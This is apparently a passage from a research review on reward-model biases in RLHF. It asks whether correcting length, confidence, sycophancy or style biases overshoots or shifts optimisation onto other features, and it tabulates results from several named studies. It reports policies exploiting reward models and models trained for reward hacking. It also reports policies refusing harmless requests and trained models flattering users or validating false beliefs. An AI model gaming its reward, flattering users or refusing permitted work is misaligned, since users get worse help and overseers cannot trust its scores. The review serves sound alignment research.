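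Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution, in which optimisation moves from length to confidence while true quality falls. Their results support a more modest interpretation. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. In the linear model of the previous section, removing the reward for length lowers quality only because good answers tend to be long, whatever happens to confidence. The fall in accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that pressure moved to confidence. The researchers also did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence among the penalised policy's answers.

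The stronger penalty also pushed answers well below their starting length. Training without a penalty lengthened them by only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204. The average was 188 with $\lambda = 4$, close to the starting length, and 170 with $\lambda = 8$, 22 tokens below it. The $\lambda = 4$ policy lost 4 points on TriviaQA and gained 2 in confidence, but both intervals overlap those of the unpenalised runs. The clear harm therefore comes from what is arguably an overcorrection, and the evidence that merely cancelling out a length bias does harm is weak.

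Answers may have grown so little because the reward model's developers had already curated its training data against length bias, so the experiment added a second length correction. Fein and colleagues even list the model among those that give lower scores to correct but wordy answers. Training also cut answers off at 256 tokens, which limited how much a length bias could lengthen them.

The intervals at $\lambda = 8$ are wide, extending about 12 points either side of the four-run average. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would put a single run's accuracy within about 3 points of its true value, so the extra width must come from large differences between the runs and from averaging only four of them.

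It is also odd that accuracy fell so far on a test that asks for only a short answer and a number, where there is almost nothing to shorten. The penalised policies may have refused to answer more often, or answered in fragments. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals, but they think more refusals are unlikely to explain the result, partly because the grader compared answers with reference answers. However, a refusal graded that way counts as wrong, so refusals would have to be counted to find out whether they explain the drop.

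The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and applied the penalty during policy training. A reward model retrained to ignore length might behave differently, because retraining also changes the weights on its other features.

### The links between length, hedging and flattery

The rise in confidence has a plausible cause. In an appendix, Lamparth and colleagues collect earlier findings on how these features are related. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models can write longer answers when they are unsure, because they hedge and elaborate, and that these wordy answers recalled fewer facts than concise ones. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models score the same answer higher when it ends with a higher confidence rating. This preference may come partly from human judgement, since Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that people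 miss more factual errors in assertive text.

Under a length penalty, then, a hedge lowers the policy's reward both because it adds tokens and because the reward model scores hedged answers lower. Without the penalty, any reward for length would partly offset the lower score for hedging. This could explain why confidence stayed flat in the unpenalised runs, although 600 steps may have been too few for a preference for confidence to show.

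Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also express more doubt as they backtrack and try alternatives. Some of the extra length is useful work, and Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that penalising it throughout training lowered performance.

Flattery has a less consistent relationship with length. In the Reddit study by Lamparth and colleagues, replies that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than other replies after adjusting for the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), and 73.3 characters shorter without the adjustment. Six of the eight models showed this pattern. A language model labelled the replies and classed 39% of them as endorsements.

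The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the researchers used the models' yes-or-no verdicts, the difference was only 15 characters, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. The two measures agreed on only 72% of replies. The verdict came from a separate query, so only the endorsement label describes the text whose length the researchers measured. With either measure, the study is observational, so it shows which replies tend to be short but not whether a policy that learns to write shorter replies becomes more flattering.

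At about four characters per token, 124.5 characters is roughly 31 tokens, or 2.5 points under the $\lambda = 8$ penalty. The penalised policies' sycophancy scores did not clearly change, although one might expect these policies to flatter more as a result. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy was already so sycophantic that it had little room to get worse. That explanation is weak, because the unpenalised policies dropped 58% of their correct answers under pushback and could have dropped many more. A better explanation may be that giving in to "Are you sure?" is a different behaviour from siding with someone who tells a one-sided story.

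Research on warmth found the same association between brevity and agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that five language models trained to sound warmer became less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), summarizing the version published in *Nature*, report that the warm models were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877.

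Warmth training shows that training aimed only at tone can change both sycophancy and factual accuracy. It isn't an example of a correction going wrong, because it adds a trait that developers want and doesn't remove a bias. It also involved no reward model, since the researchers fine-tuned the models directly on warmer conversations.

Beigi and colleagues (2026) studied how a reward model internally represents answers that exploit its biases. Flattering answers and padded answers occupied almost the same region of the model's representation space, and a policy trained to exploit one bias also exploited the other more. If that pattern is typical, a length correction should reduce flattery, whereas in the Reddit data it would favour flattery. The direction of the effect probably depends on whether the policy flatters by adding praise or by leaving out criticism.

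### Reward models that overshoot the target

For reward models themselves, there is stronger evidence that correction overshoots on the targeted bias than that it worsens other biases. The clearest example is the reversed length bias described in the first section, which Fein and colleagues measured on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171, and wordier rewrites of the correct ones 477. A good reward model should rank the original correct solution and its wordier rewrite above the wrong solution equally often.

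Of the five reward models, the older one gave wordy solutions higher scores, while several recent ones gave them lower scores. These recent models often scored a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one, so their bias towards brevity is harmful.

The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the old and new models differ in much more than their preference data. Singhal and colleagues (2024) came closer by balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in three preference datasets and retraining the reward model on each, as Lamparth and colleagues summarise. The correction slightly overshot on two datasets, where the correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13 and from 0.55 to −0.09. It nearly failed on the third, where the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

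A bias that has reversed on one task can persist on others. Fein and colleagues report that the Skywork model from the penalty experiment still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.267 between length and score. Some of that correlation may reflect real quality. But a developer who saw only this number might add a length penalty and worsen the model's treatment of long mathematical solutions.

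Corrections for confidence can also overshoot, and they can do more harm to reward models that already use confidence sensibly. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model preferred high confidence on the questions it got right. They then removed the confidence signal from the models' activations at different strengths. For one 8-billion-parameter model, full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork model from the penalty experiment, half-strength removal left the correlation at 0.35 and full removal cut it to 0.13. At 1.5 times full strength, the correlation was close to zero in all five models.

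The same approach did not work for sycophancy. The researchers could not make reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with correct ones or causing some other trade-off. They conclude that the model's internal signal for agreeing with the user overlaps with signals useful for judging answers.

### Other single corrections in policies

When a reward model overcorrects for a bias, the policy trained against it can overcorrect too. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, trained one policy against a standard reward model and another against a reward model trained on length-balanced data. The second policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. A language-model judge preferred its answers in 25% of comparisons and the first policy's in 45%. Balancing also more than doubled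 the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, which suggests that it removed reward for useful detail.

Sometimes a policy goes on exploiting its reward model after a length correction. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained several policies with PPO and tested a length correction as one of their baselines. It adds

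$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{N}\right)s$$

to each score, where $s$ is a running average of how widely the scores vary and $N$ was 250 tokens for dialogue. A 125-token answer therefore gains half a standard deviation and a 500-token answer loses a whole one. Unlike a fixed charge per token, this correction keeps the same strength relative to the reward model's scores.

With plain PPO, the policies' GPT-4-judged win rate against their own starting point fell sharply late in training. The length correction made training steadier, but the win rate still declined towards the end. Miao and colleagues attribute the decline to habits that length does not capture, such as excessive caution, and give examples of policies refusing harmless requests.

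Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to caution. But Miao and colleagues did not measure whether refusals were more common with the correction than without it. Their reward model's training data included judgements of harmlessness, so the model may have favoured caution even without the correction. In that case, the length correction left an existing bias in place and did not cause bias substitution.

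Consistency training teaches a language model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains something misleading, such as a user's wrong answer. One version matches the model's words across the two prompts, and another matches its internal activations. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied these and five related methods to models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the rate of each kind of misbehaviour.

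| Misbehaviour | Matching words | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the test of a task) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |
| Reliance on spurious correlations | −13.2 | +9.5 |

Each row comes from different models, each trained to have a single fault, so the results do not show one bias rising in a model as another falls. In the sycophantic models, training that targeted sycophancy made it worse on average, although the word-matching result was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani explain that these models were already sycophantic without any prompting, so learning to be consistent reinforced the sycophancy. Across their methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models and fell by 0.2 in models that were already instruction-tuned. The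 five methods that train on labels the model generates itself had no systematic effect on spurious correlations, which fell in half of the runs.

A separate test in the same study measured an effect on a behavior the training did not target. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests scored from 0 to 1, the models' average compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The models still refused most of the requests.

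The results differ for ordinary chat models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four consistency methods to two such models, using multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less, usually with some benefit for other kinds of hint, and lowered accuracy on questions without hints by at most 5 points. But the models also followed correct hints far less often. On the same questions, the drop in the influence of correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints. The training reduced the models' reliance on hints in general without teaching them to distinguish correct hints from wrong ones.

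One of these runs comes close to real bias substitution. The method rewards a model for giving the hinted letter about as often with the hint as without it. After training, the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-it, answered D on 54% of questions that contained no hint. A model that usually answers D will rarely follow a hint towards A, B or C, so its new position bias made it look more resistant to hints than it was. Gupta and colleagues therefore recounted the results, treating every wrong answer as following the hint and leaving out questions where the letter the model chose most often was correct. By this measure, training removed only 18% of hint-following when the hint came just after the answer options, and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt.

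## What happens when several biases are corrected together?

Developers usually want to remove several biases, and a correction that works alone may fail alongside others. Two corrections can remove the same signal twice, as the separately fitted penalties did in the linear model, or one can undo the other. The clearest test would be to apply each correction alone, then all together, and measure every bias in every version of the reward model. Published studies have run parts of this test.

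### Pooling training examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues correct a bias by adding training pairs in which the biased answer is the rejected one. They start from pairs in the Skywork preference data where neither answer shows the bias. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add the bias, for example by inserting jargon, and the chosen answer stays the same. For jargon and lists, they also mix in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They then fine-tune four reward models on the resulting data for three epochs.

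Skew is how often a reward model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the majority of three human judges. The researchers first fine-tuned the model separately for each of five biases. They then pooled the examples for length, jargon and vagueness, where the separate runs had reduced miscalibration, and fine-tuned on all of them at once. The table gives changes in percentage points.

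| Bias | Skew, single run | Skew, joint run | Miscalibration, single run | Miscalibration, joint run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −14.9 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | about −24 | −17.0 | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | about −22.5 | −22.7 | −17.9 |

The joint run lowered length skew from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. It lowered jargon skew from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Its effects on length and jargon were nearly as large as those in the single runs, and its effect on vagueness was about three quarters as large. The smaller effect on vagueness may be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the single vagueness run extends from −43.2 to −16.5. The joint run also used 500 examples per bias, compared with 750 to 1,000 in the single runs.

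These figures don't rule out interference between the corrections. The joint change in length skew combines the effect of the length examples, the off-target effects of the jargon and vagueness examples, and any interaction. If the length examples account for −15.2 points, as they did alone, the other effects add up to +0.3 points. They could all be close to zero, or they could be large and cancel out. Measuring length skew in the model trained only on the jargon examples would help to separate them, but Bharadwaj and colleagues report each single-bias model only on its own bias.

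The paper also doesn't report how the joint run affected lists or sycophancy. Training against vague answers could plausibly have lowered the scores of lists, because the paper's own example of a vague answer is a string of short headings, and a reward model might learn from such examples to penalize structure in general.

The joint run left out the list and sycophancy corrections, which had worked less well alone. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% after the list correction and from 40.6% to 44.4% after the sycophancy correction, although neither rise is statistically significant. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both to overcorrection, because the original reward models favored lists about as much as people did and favored flattery less. The design of the pairs makes this likely. Every rewritten pair puts the feature in the losing answer, so training lowers the model's preference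 for the feature, and nothing in those pairs keeps that preference from falling below the human level.

The length correction had a related weakness. Both runs cut length skew by about 15 points but miscalibration by less than 4, so the models preferred long answers less often without getting much better at identifying the long answers people dislike. The joint run's average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

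### Removing several directions at once

Fein and colleagues edit a reward model that is already trained. For each bias, they run contrasting answers through the model, such as the same answer with and without a hedge, and record the last layer's activations at the final token. The average for hedged answers minus the average for direct ones, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. Nulling a direction means removing the part of a new answer's activations $h$ that lies along it, just before the model turns $h$ into a score. For $K$ directions at strength $\alpha$, the edit is

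$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k^{\top} h)\, p_k.$$

This formula works only if the directions are perpendicular, and directions for related biases usually overlap. Suppose the activations have three coordinates, $h = (2, 1, 3)$, the length direction is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the hedging direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The component of $h$ along each direction is 2. Subtracting both components from $h$ leaves $(-1.2, -0.6, 3)$, whose component along each direction is −1.2, so the edit has reversed both biases.

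Fein and colleagues avoid this with Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which keeps the first direction, removes the second direction's component along the first, and rescales the remainder to length 1. Here the second direction becomes $(0, 1, 0)$, and full-strength nulling of both directions leaves $(0, 0, 3)$. Starting with hedging instead gives the directions $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, and nulling them also leaves $(0, 0, 3)$.

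The order makes no difference because both pairs of directions span the same plane, and the edit removes everything in that plane. The sum $\sum_k p_k p_k^{\top}$ is the projection onto the plane for any pair of perpendicular unit directions that span it. The same argument holds for partial removal if every direction has the same $\alpha$, but the order matters when the strengths differ. For example, removing all of length and half of hedging leaves $(0, 0.5, 3)$ if length comes first and $(0.6, 0.8, 3)$ if hedging comes first. Developers may well want unequal strengths, since the best strength for the confidence correction varied from model to model.

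In this example, the two corrections interact, since the joint edit is smaller than the sum of the separate edits. This interaction is useful because it stops the edit from removing the overlap twice.

Fein and colleagues then nulled four biases together: length, answer position, hedging and stated confidence (a "low", "medium" or "high" label on the answer). They report accuracy on RewardBench 2 for each correction alone and for the combination, which is enough to calculate the interaction. The table leaves out the oldest model, whose accuracy of 26.4% is barely better than guessing.

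| Reward model | Accuracy before (%) | Sum of four separate changes | Joint change | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | −3.4 | −1.9 | +1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The interactions are small and differ in sign, which is roughly what noise would produce. The paper's statistical test checks only whether accuracy fell by less than 5 points. This is lenient, because about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

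The scores changed far more than the rankings. In one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers was 20.2 before any edit. It fell to 19.8 with length nulled, 11.9 with position nulled, 5.2 with hedging nulled, and 5.0 with all three nulled. The separate reductions add up to 23.7, more than the entire gap, so the position and hedging corrections evidently remove much of the same signal. A policy trained on the edited scores with the same $\beta$ would get only about a quarter of the original push towards better answers.

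The study does not measure the biases after the combined edit. Several corrections worked well alone. Nulling length raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, and nulling hedging cut the average accuracy penalty for a hedged correct answer from 22.6 points to almost zero. In theory, these gains should persist after the combined edit, at least on average over the answers used to define the directions, because the edit removes each direction completely, but this is not guaranteed for new answers.

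The combination also leaves out sycophancy, the bias that nulling handled worst. The table gives the AllenAI model's results before and after nulling the direction for agreement with the user. Lower is better in the middle column, which covers questions the model got right unaided, and higher is better in the last column, which covers those it got wrong unaided.

| Dataset | Gives in to a wrong suggestion (%) | Accepts a correct suggestion (%) |
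|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 75.6 → 88.7 | 96.3 → 27.6 |
| MMLU | 50.0 → 36.2 | 82.6 → 37.2 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5 → 23.2 | 70.1 → 27.5 |
| BigBench | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |

On three datasets, the model got better at resisting wrong suggestions but lost most of its ability to benefit from correct ones. On mathematics, it got worse at both. Across all five reward models and four datasets, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell in 17 of 20 cases, and acceptance of correct ones fell in 18.

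A further test by Fein and colleagues suggests why. A simple linear classifier trained on the AllenAI model's activations told long answers from short ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996), and removing a single direction reduced this to about chance (0.509). But no classifier cleanly separated harmful agreement from helpful agreement in any of the five models (AUROC 0.49 to 0.77). A linear edit can't remove harmful agreement and keep the helpful kind if the two are barely distinguishable in the activations.

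### Fixing neurons linked to five style features

CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, acts on individual neurons. It first measures five features in 500 RewardBench examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap (the share of an answer's words that also occur in the prompt). It then correlates each neuron's activation with each feature and selects the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM holds those neurons at their median activations, so differences in the features can't affect the score through them. A neuron that tracks both length and paragraph breaks is still set to its median only once.

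$k$ sets the strength of each correction. The developers chose all five values of $k$ together by trying 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations. They ended up selecting 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger one.

They then tested accuracy on pairs where the better answer has less of a feature, so a bias towards that feature would mislead the model. For comparison, the last column shows a much simpler correction, a fixed penalty on length alone.

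| Feature the better answer has less of | GRM | GRM with CIRM | FsfairX | FsfairX with CIRM | FsfairX with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.3 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 85.1 |
| Paragraphs | 90.7 | 89.6 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 86.6 |
| Overlap | 89.9 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 85.6 | 85.6 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 77.3 |

Accuracy on the paragraph pairs fell in both models, so this bias got worse even though CIRM targets it. The paper suggests that the corrections interact. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that those neurons also carry useful information. Ruling this out would require testing the paragraph correction alone.

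Most of CIRM's effects are tiny. For FsfairX, the length penalty improved accuracy more than CIRM did on every feature in the table. This included an 11-point gain on paragraphs, which the penalty doesn't target, but the gain is unsurprising because longer answers tend to have more paragraphs. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the better answer is longer.

The same penalty badly overcorrected GRM, which had less length bias to begin with. When the researchers used GRM to choose the best and worst of five answers to a prompt, the best was the longer of the two in 54.9% of cases. With the penalty, this fell to 25.7%.

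Average accuracy can hide such a reversal. Another length-only correction, which subtracts a fitted curve of score against length, kept FsfairX's overall accuracy on RM-Bench at 71.3%. But accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy comparisons, where the right answer has the richer style, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on Hard ones. CIRM left FsfairX's style preference almost unchanged, so the model's accuracy stayed close to the original, at 89.0% on Easy comparisons and 49.0% on Hard ones.

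The study also trained policies on answers that the corrected reward models had ranked, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. With GRM's rankings, the length penalty raised the policy's average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66, even though answers became shorter. With CIRM instead of the length penalty, the average was 0.49. The paper describes the rise as bias amplification, but the evidence for this is weak. The test has 80 two-turn questions, so the difference amounts to at most 26 exclamation marks, and the penalty had made GRM's rankings favour exclamation marks less often. With FsfairX, the length penalty caused no rise.

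CIRM was never run with only one bias corrected, but one experiment removes each of the five corrections in turn. It uses FsfairX and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with reference answers. The experiment reports the win rate after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Corrections applied | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| All five | 39.5 |
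| All but length | 37.1 |
| All but paragraphs | 38.2 |
| All but overlap | 40.0 |
| All but exclamation marks | 37.1 |
| All but bold text | 38.4 |

If the corrections contributed independently, the losses from removing each one would add up to the total gain of 1.7 points. They add up to 6.7 points, so either the corrections reinforce one another or these differences are mostly noise. Noise seems more likely, since it is hard to see why a correction for exclamation marks would matter as much as one for length, and the paper gives no error ranges.

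### Penalties during training

Other methods build the correction into the reward model's training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a score that would stay the same if only the spurious feature changed. Testing this directly would require a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that is identical in every other way, which nobody can write. They therefore impose a weaker condition, that scores should have the same distribution whatever the value of the feature. For length, they sort answers into bins and add a penalty:

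$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are.

The condition is too strict when the feature is correlated with quality. In the sycophancy experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" opens the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. A perfect reward model that gave chosen answers 1 and rejected answers 0 would average 0.8 on answers with the phrase and 0.2 on answers without it, so the method would penalize it even though it scored every answer correctly. A second, conditional version of the method compares chosen answers only with chosen answers and rejected only with rejected, so the perfect model incurs no penalty.

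The results fit this reasoning. After PPO training with an ordinary reward model, on 92.7% of test prompts all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. But the conditional version isn't always better. On IMDB film reviews, where the task was to classify sentiment without relying on concepts such as "music" or "acting", it reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy on reviews mentioning the concept from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional version raised that accuracy to 88.0% but reduced the bias less.

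Wang, Zhao and colleagues also treat length bias and demographic discrimination, but they use separate training data and models for each of the four biases. Their paper therefore shows that one technique works for several biases separately, but they did not test correcting them together.

The discrimination experiment comes closest to a joint correction, because its penalty covers 60 demographic groups at once. On questions that test implicit discrimination, the conditional version lowered the average effect of demographic attributes on the policy's decisions from 0.224 to 0.158. The effect of age fell from 0.261 to 0.060 and that of race from 0.230 to 0.181, but the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264, which the average alone does not show. The unconditional version lowered all three effects. The results have no error ranges, so the rise for gender may be due to chance.

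PRISM, from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalises several features in a single model. Li, Cheng and colleagues do the same for length and sycophancy, with a different kind of penalty. PRISM measures length and vocabulary variety by simple rules and has GPT-4o rate properties such as sycophancy and tone from 0 to 10. For each training pair it then uses the loss

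$$-\log \sigma(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2.$$

$\Delta r$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. $K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when their features differ. $\mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)$ is the correlation between the scores and feature $j$ in a batch of examples.

The first term puts slightly more weight on pairs that style alone can't separate. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the highest value in training, and a lead of 1 point, the loss is 0.341 when the features match and 0.313 when they differ completely. The second term penalises the biases more directly, but because it is a sum, it can fall while one bias grows if another shrinks by enough. Correlations of 0.5 with length and 0.2 with sycophancy contribute 0.29. Changing them to 0.4 and 0.3 lowers the total to 0.25, even though the correlation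 with sycophancy rises by half.

GPT-4o also rates each answer's helpfulness, and the paper lists this rating with the extracted shortcut features. If the rating is penalized like the other features, training discourages the reward model from rewarding something very close to what it is supposed to measure.

Despite these concerns, PRISM is more accurate than an ordinary reward model with the same base model and training data on three of four RewardBench categories. It scores 68.3% compared with 65.1% on Chat Hard, 91.1% compared with 87.8% on Safety, and 93.1% compared with 86.4% on Reasoning. On Chat, it scores slightly lower, at 98.7% compared with 99.4%.

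The evidence that PRISM removes the biases is weaker. Ye and colleagues report almost no correlation between its scores and length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. But on the same benchmark it gets 90.6% of Easy comparisons right and only 46.9% of Hard ones, while a model whose scores didn't depend on style would do about equally well on both. Five of the twelve other models in their comparison do better than PRISM on Hard. PRISM may still favour Markdown formatting, which isn't among the features Ye and colleagues name. The correlation also pools answers to different prompts, which may hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues found that the fitted length curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but left a clear one within prompts. Ye and colleagues ran no version with a single penalty, so the benefit of combining the penalties is unknown.

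*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) similarly splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the score and a part that should not. On mathematical answers, the model's average scores barely vary with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. The paper tests sycophancy separately, on open-ended dialogue.

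Some methods try to correct biases without naming every feature. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, CROME, by Srivastava and colleagues, uses data augmentation to separate quality from style. The refusal rates they reported, mentioned earlier, are a rare measurement of such a broad correction's off-target effects.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* also proves that some unnamed biases can be removed under certain assumptions, including that each labeller's reward is a linear function of some underlying factors. The method recovers the factors that all labellers share and discards the rest, which would remove many individual biases in one step. But it can't remove a bias that every labeller has, so if they all favour long answers, length would count as part of quality.

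### How the joint tests compare

With $n$ corrections there are $2^n$ possible combinations, including none at all. The third column shows how many of them each study tested.

| Method | Biases corrected | Joint or separate | Biases measured beyond those corrected | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled examples | Length, jargon, vagueness | Both: 5 of 8 combinations | None | About 0.9% lower on RewardBench |
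| Probe nulling | Length, position, hedging, stated confidence | Both: 7 of 16 combinations | None after the joint edit | 0 to 1.9 points lower on RewardBench 2 |
| CIRM | Length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks, bold text | Joint, and with one correction left out: 7 of 32 combinations | None | 0.1 to 0.2 points higher on RewardBench |
| Causal reward modelling | Sycophancy, length, concepts, discrimination | Separate | None | From large gains to a 16-point loss, depending on the dataset and version |
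| PRISM | Length, vocabulary variety, tone, sycophancy and others | Joint only | None | 0.7 points lower on RewardBench Chat, 3.2 to 6.7 higher on the other categories |

None of these five studies tests every combination of its corrections. To do so, Bharadwaj and colleagues would need to do three more fine-tuning runs, one for each pair of biases, and measure all five biases in every model. Probe nulling requires no retraining, and Fein and colleagues already have the directions, so they would need only new scoring runs on the same audit set to test the nine missing combinations.

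## Do safety and reasoning accuracy fall when biases are removed?

Suppose a correction changes a reward model's accuracy by +6 points on chat, +2 on mathematics, 0 on code and −4 on safety. With equal weights, the average rises by 1 point, so the correction looks like an improvement in a paper that reports only the average. But if safety accuracy started at 90%, the model now makes 14 mistakes per 100 safety prompts instead of 10.

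A category's average can hide a loss in the same way. The safety category of RM-Bench has 284 prompts that a model should refuse and 157 that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. A 4-point fall in safety accuracy could combine a 2-point gain on the harmful prompts with a loss of almost 15 points on the harmless ones.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues tested several versions of a method that reweights the training pairs. In a single run of one version, RM-Bench accuracy rose by 4.6 points on chat, 1.6 on mathematics and 0.8 on code, but fell by 2.6 on safety. Within the safety category, accuracy on harmless prompts fell by 8.8 points. Average RM-Bench accuracy still rose by about 1 point, and the RewardBench 2 score barely changed (74.0% to 74.2%).

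### Why categories should react differently

A refusal takes a sentence or two, and a helpful answer is usually much longer. Suppose the right response leads by 0.5 points on quality alone, the reward model adds 0.4 points per 100 words, and the helpful answer is 200 words longer than the refusal. The length bias then raises the helpful answer's score by 0.8 points relative to the refusal, whether or not the model should have given it. When the model should have refused, this is enough to overcome the refusal's 0.5-point lead.

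| Prompt | Right answer | Lead with the length bias | Lead with the bias removed | Lead if the correction overshoots by 0.3 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A length correction should therefore raise accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal. It should lower accuracy on prompts that call for an answer when it removes more than the bias, or when the reward model was relying on length because it could not judge quality. In this example, removing exactly the bias does not lower accuracy on the harmless prompt, because the better response still scores higher.

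In mathematics, the effect of a length correction on accuracy is harder to predict. A reward model compares answers to the same problem, so only the difference in length between right and wrong solutions matters, even though worked solutions are long. The correction raises the relative scores of wrong solutions if they are shorter because they skip steps, and lowers them if they ramble. During policy training, a length penalty can also lead the policy to save tokens by leaving out steps it needed.

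### What a drop can mean

The most worrying explanation for a drop in accuracy is that the correction removed a valid cue. If longer answers to some prompts really are better, and the reward model has no other way to detect this, it will score those answers less accurately in use as well as on the benchmark.

A drop in accuracy can also mean that the model has lost a cue that happened to match the benchmark's answers. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone, then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. Accuracy fell on pairs where the chosen answer was longer, rose on pairs where it was shorter, and fell slightly overall. Zhao and colleagues deny that the model became worse at judging answers. The chosen answer is longer in 58% of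 their test pairs, and a model that ranked by length alone would get all of those pairs right without understanding the answers.

A drop in safety or reasoning accuracy after a length correction need not mean that the reward model has lost skill, because it may only have lost a length cue that had been helping it. But accuracy would also fall if the correction had removed credit for useful detail, so the drop alone can't show which happened. Pairs of responses of equal length would be more informative, because length cannot help the model choose between them.

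RM-Bench offers something similar in its Normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style. If accuracy falls on Easy comparisons, rises on Hard ones and holds steady on Normal ones, the model has probably lost only a shortcut. A fall on Normal comparisons is more serious. This reading doesn't apply to the harmless safety prompts, because a refusal tends to be shorter than a helpful answer even when both are in the same style.

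Finally, accuracy varies between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained their uncorrected reward model with five random seeds. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.7 points on RM-Bench overall, but 4.0 points on Hard comparisons for harmless safety prompts. A drop of a few points in a small category, measured in one run, is therefore weak evidence that removing a bias reduced accuracy.

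### Refusals and helpful answers under data reweighting

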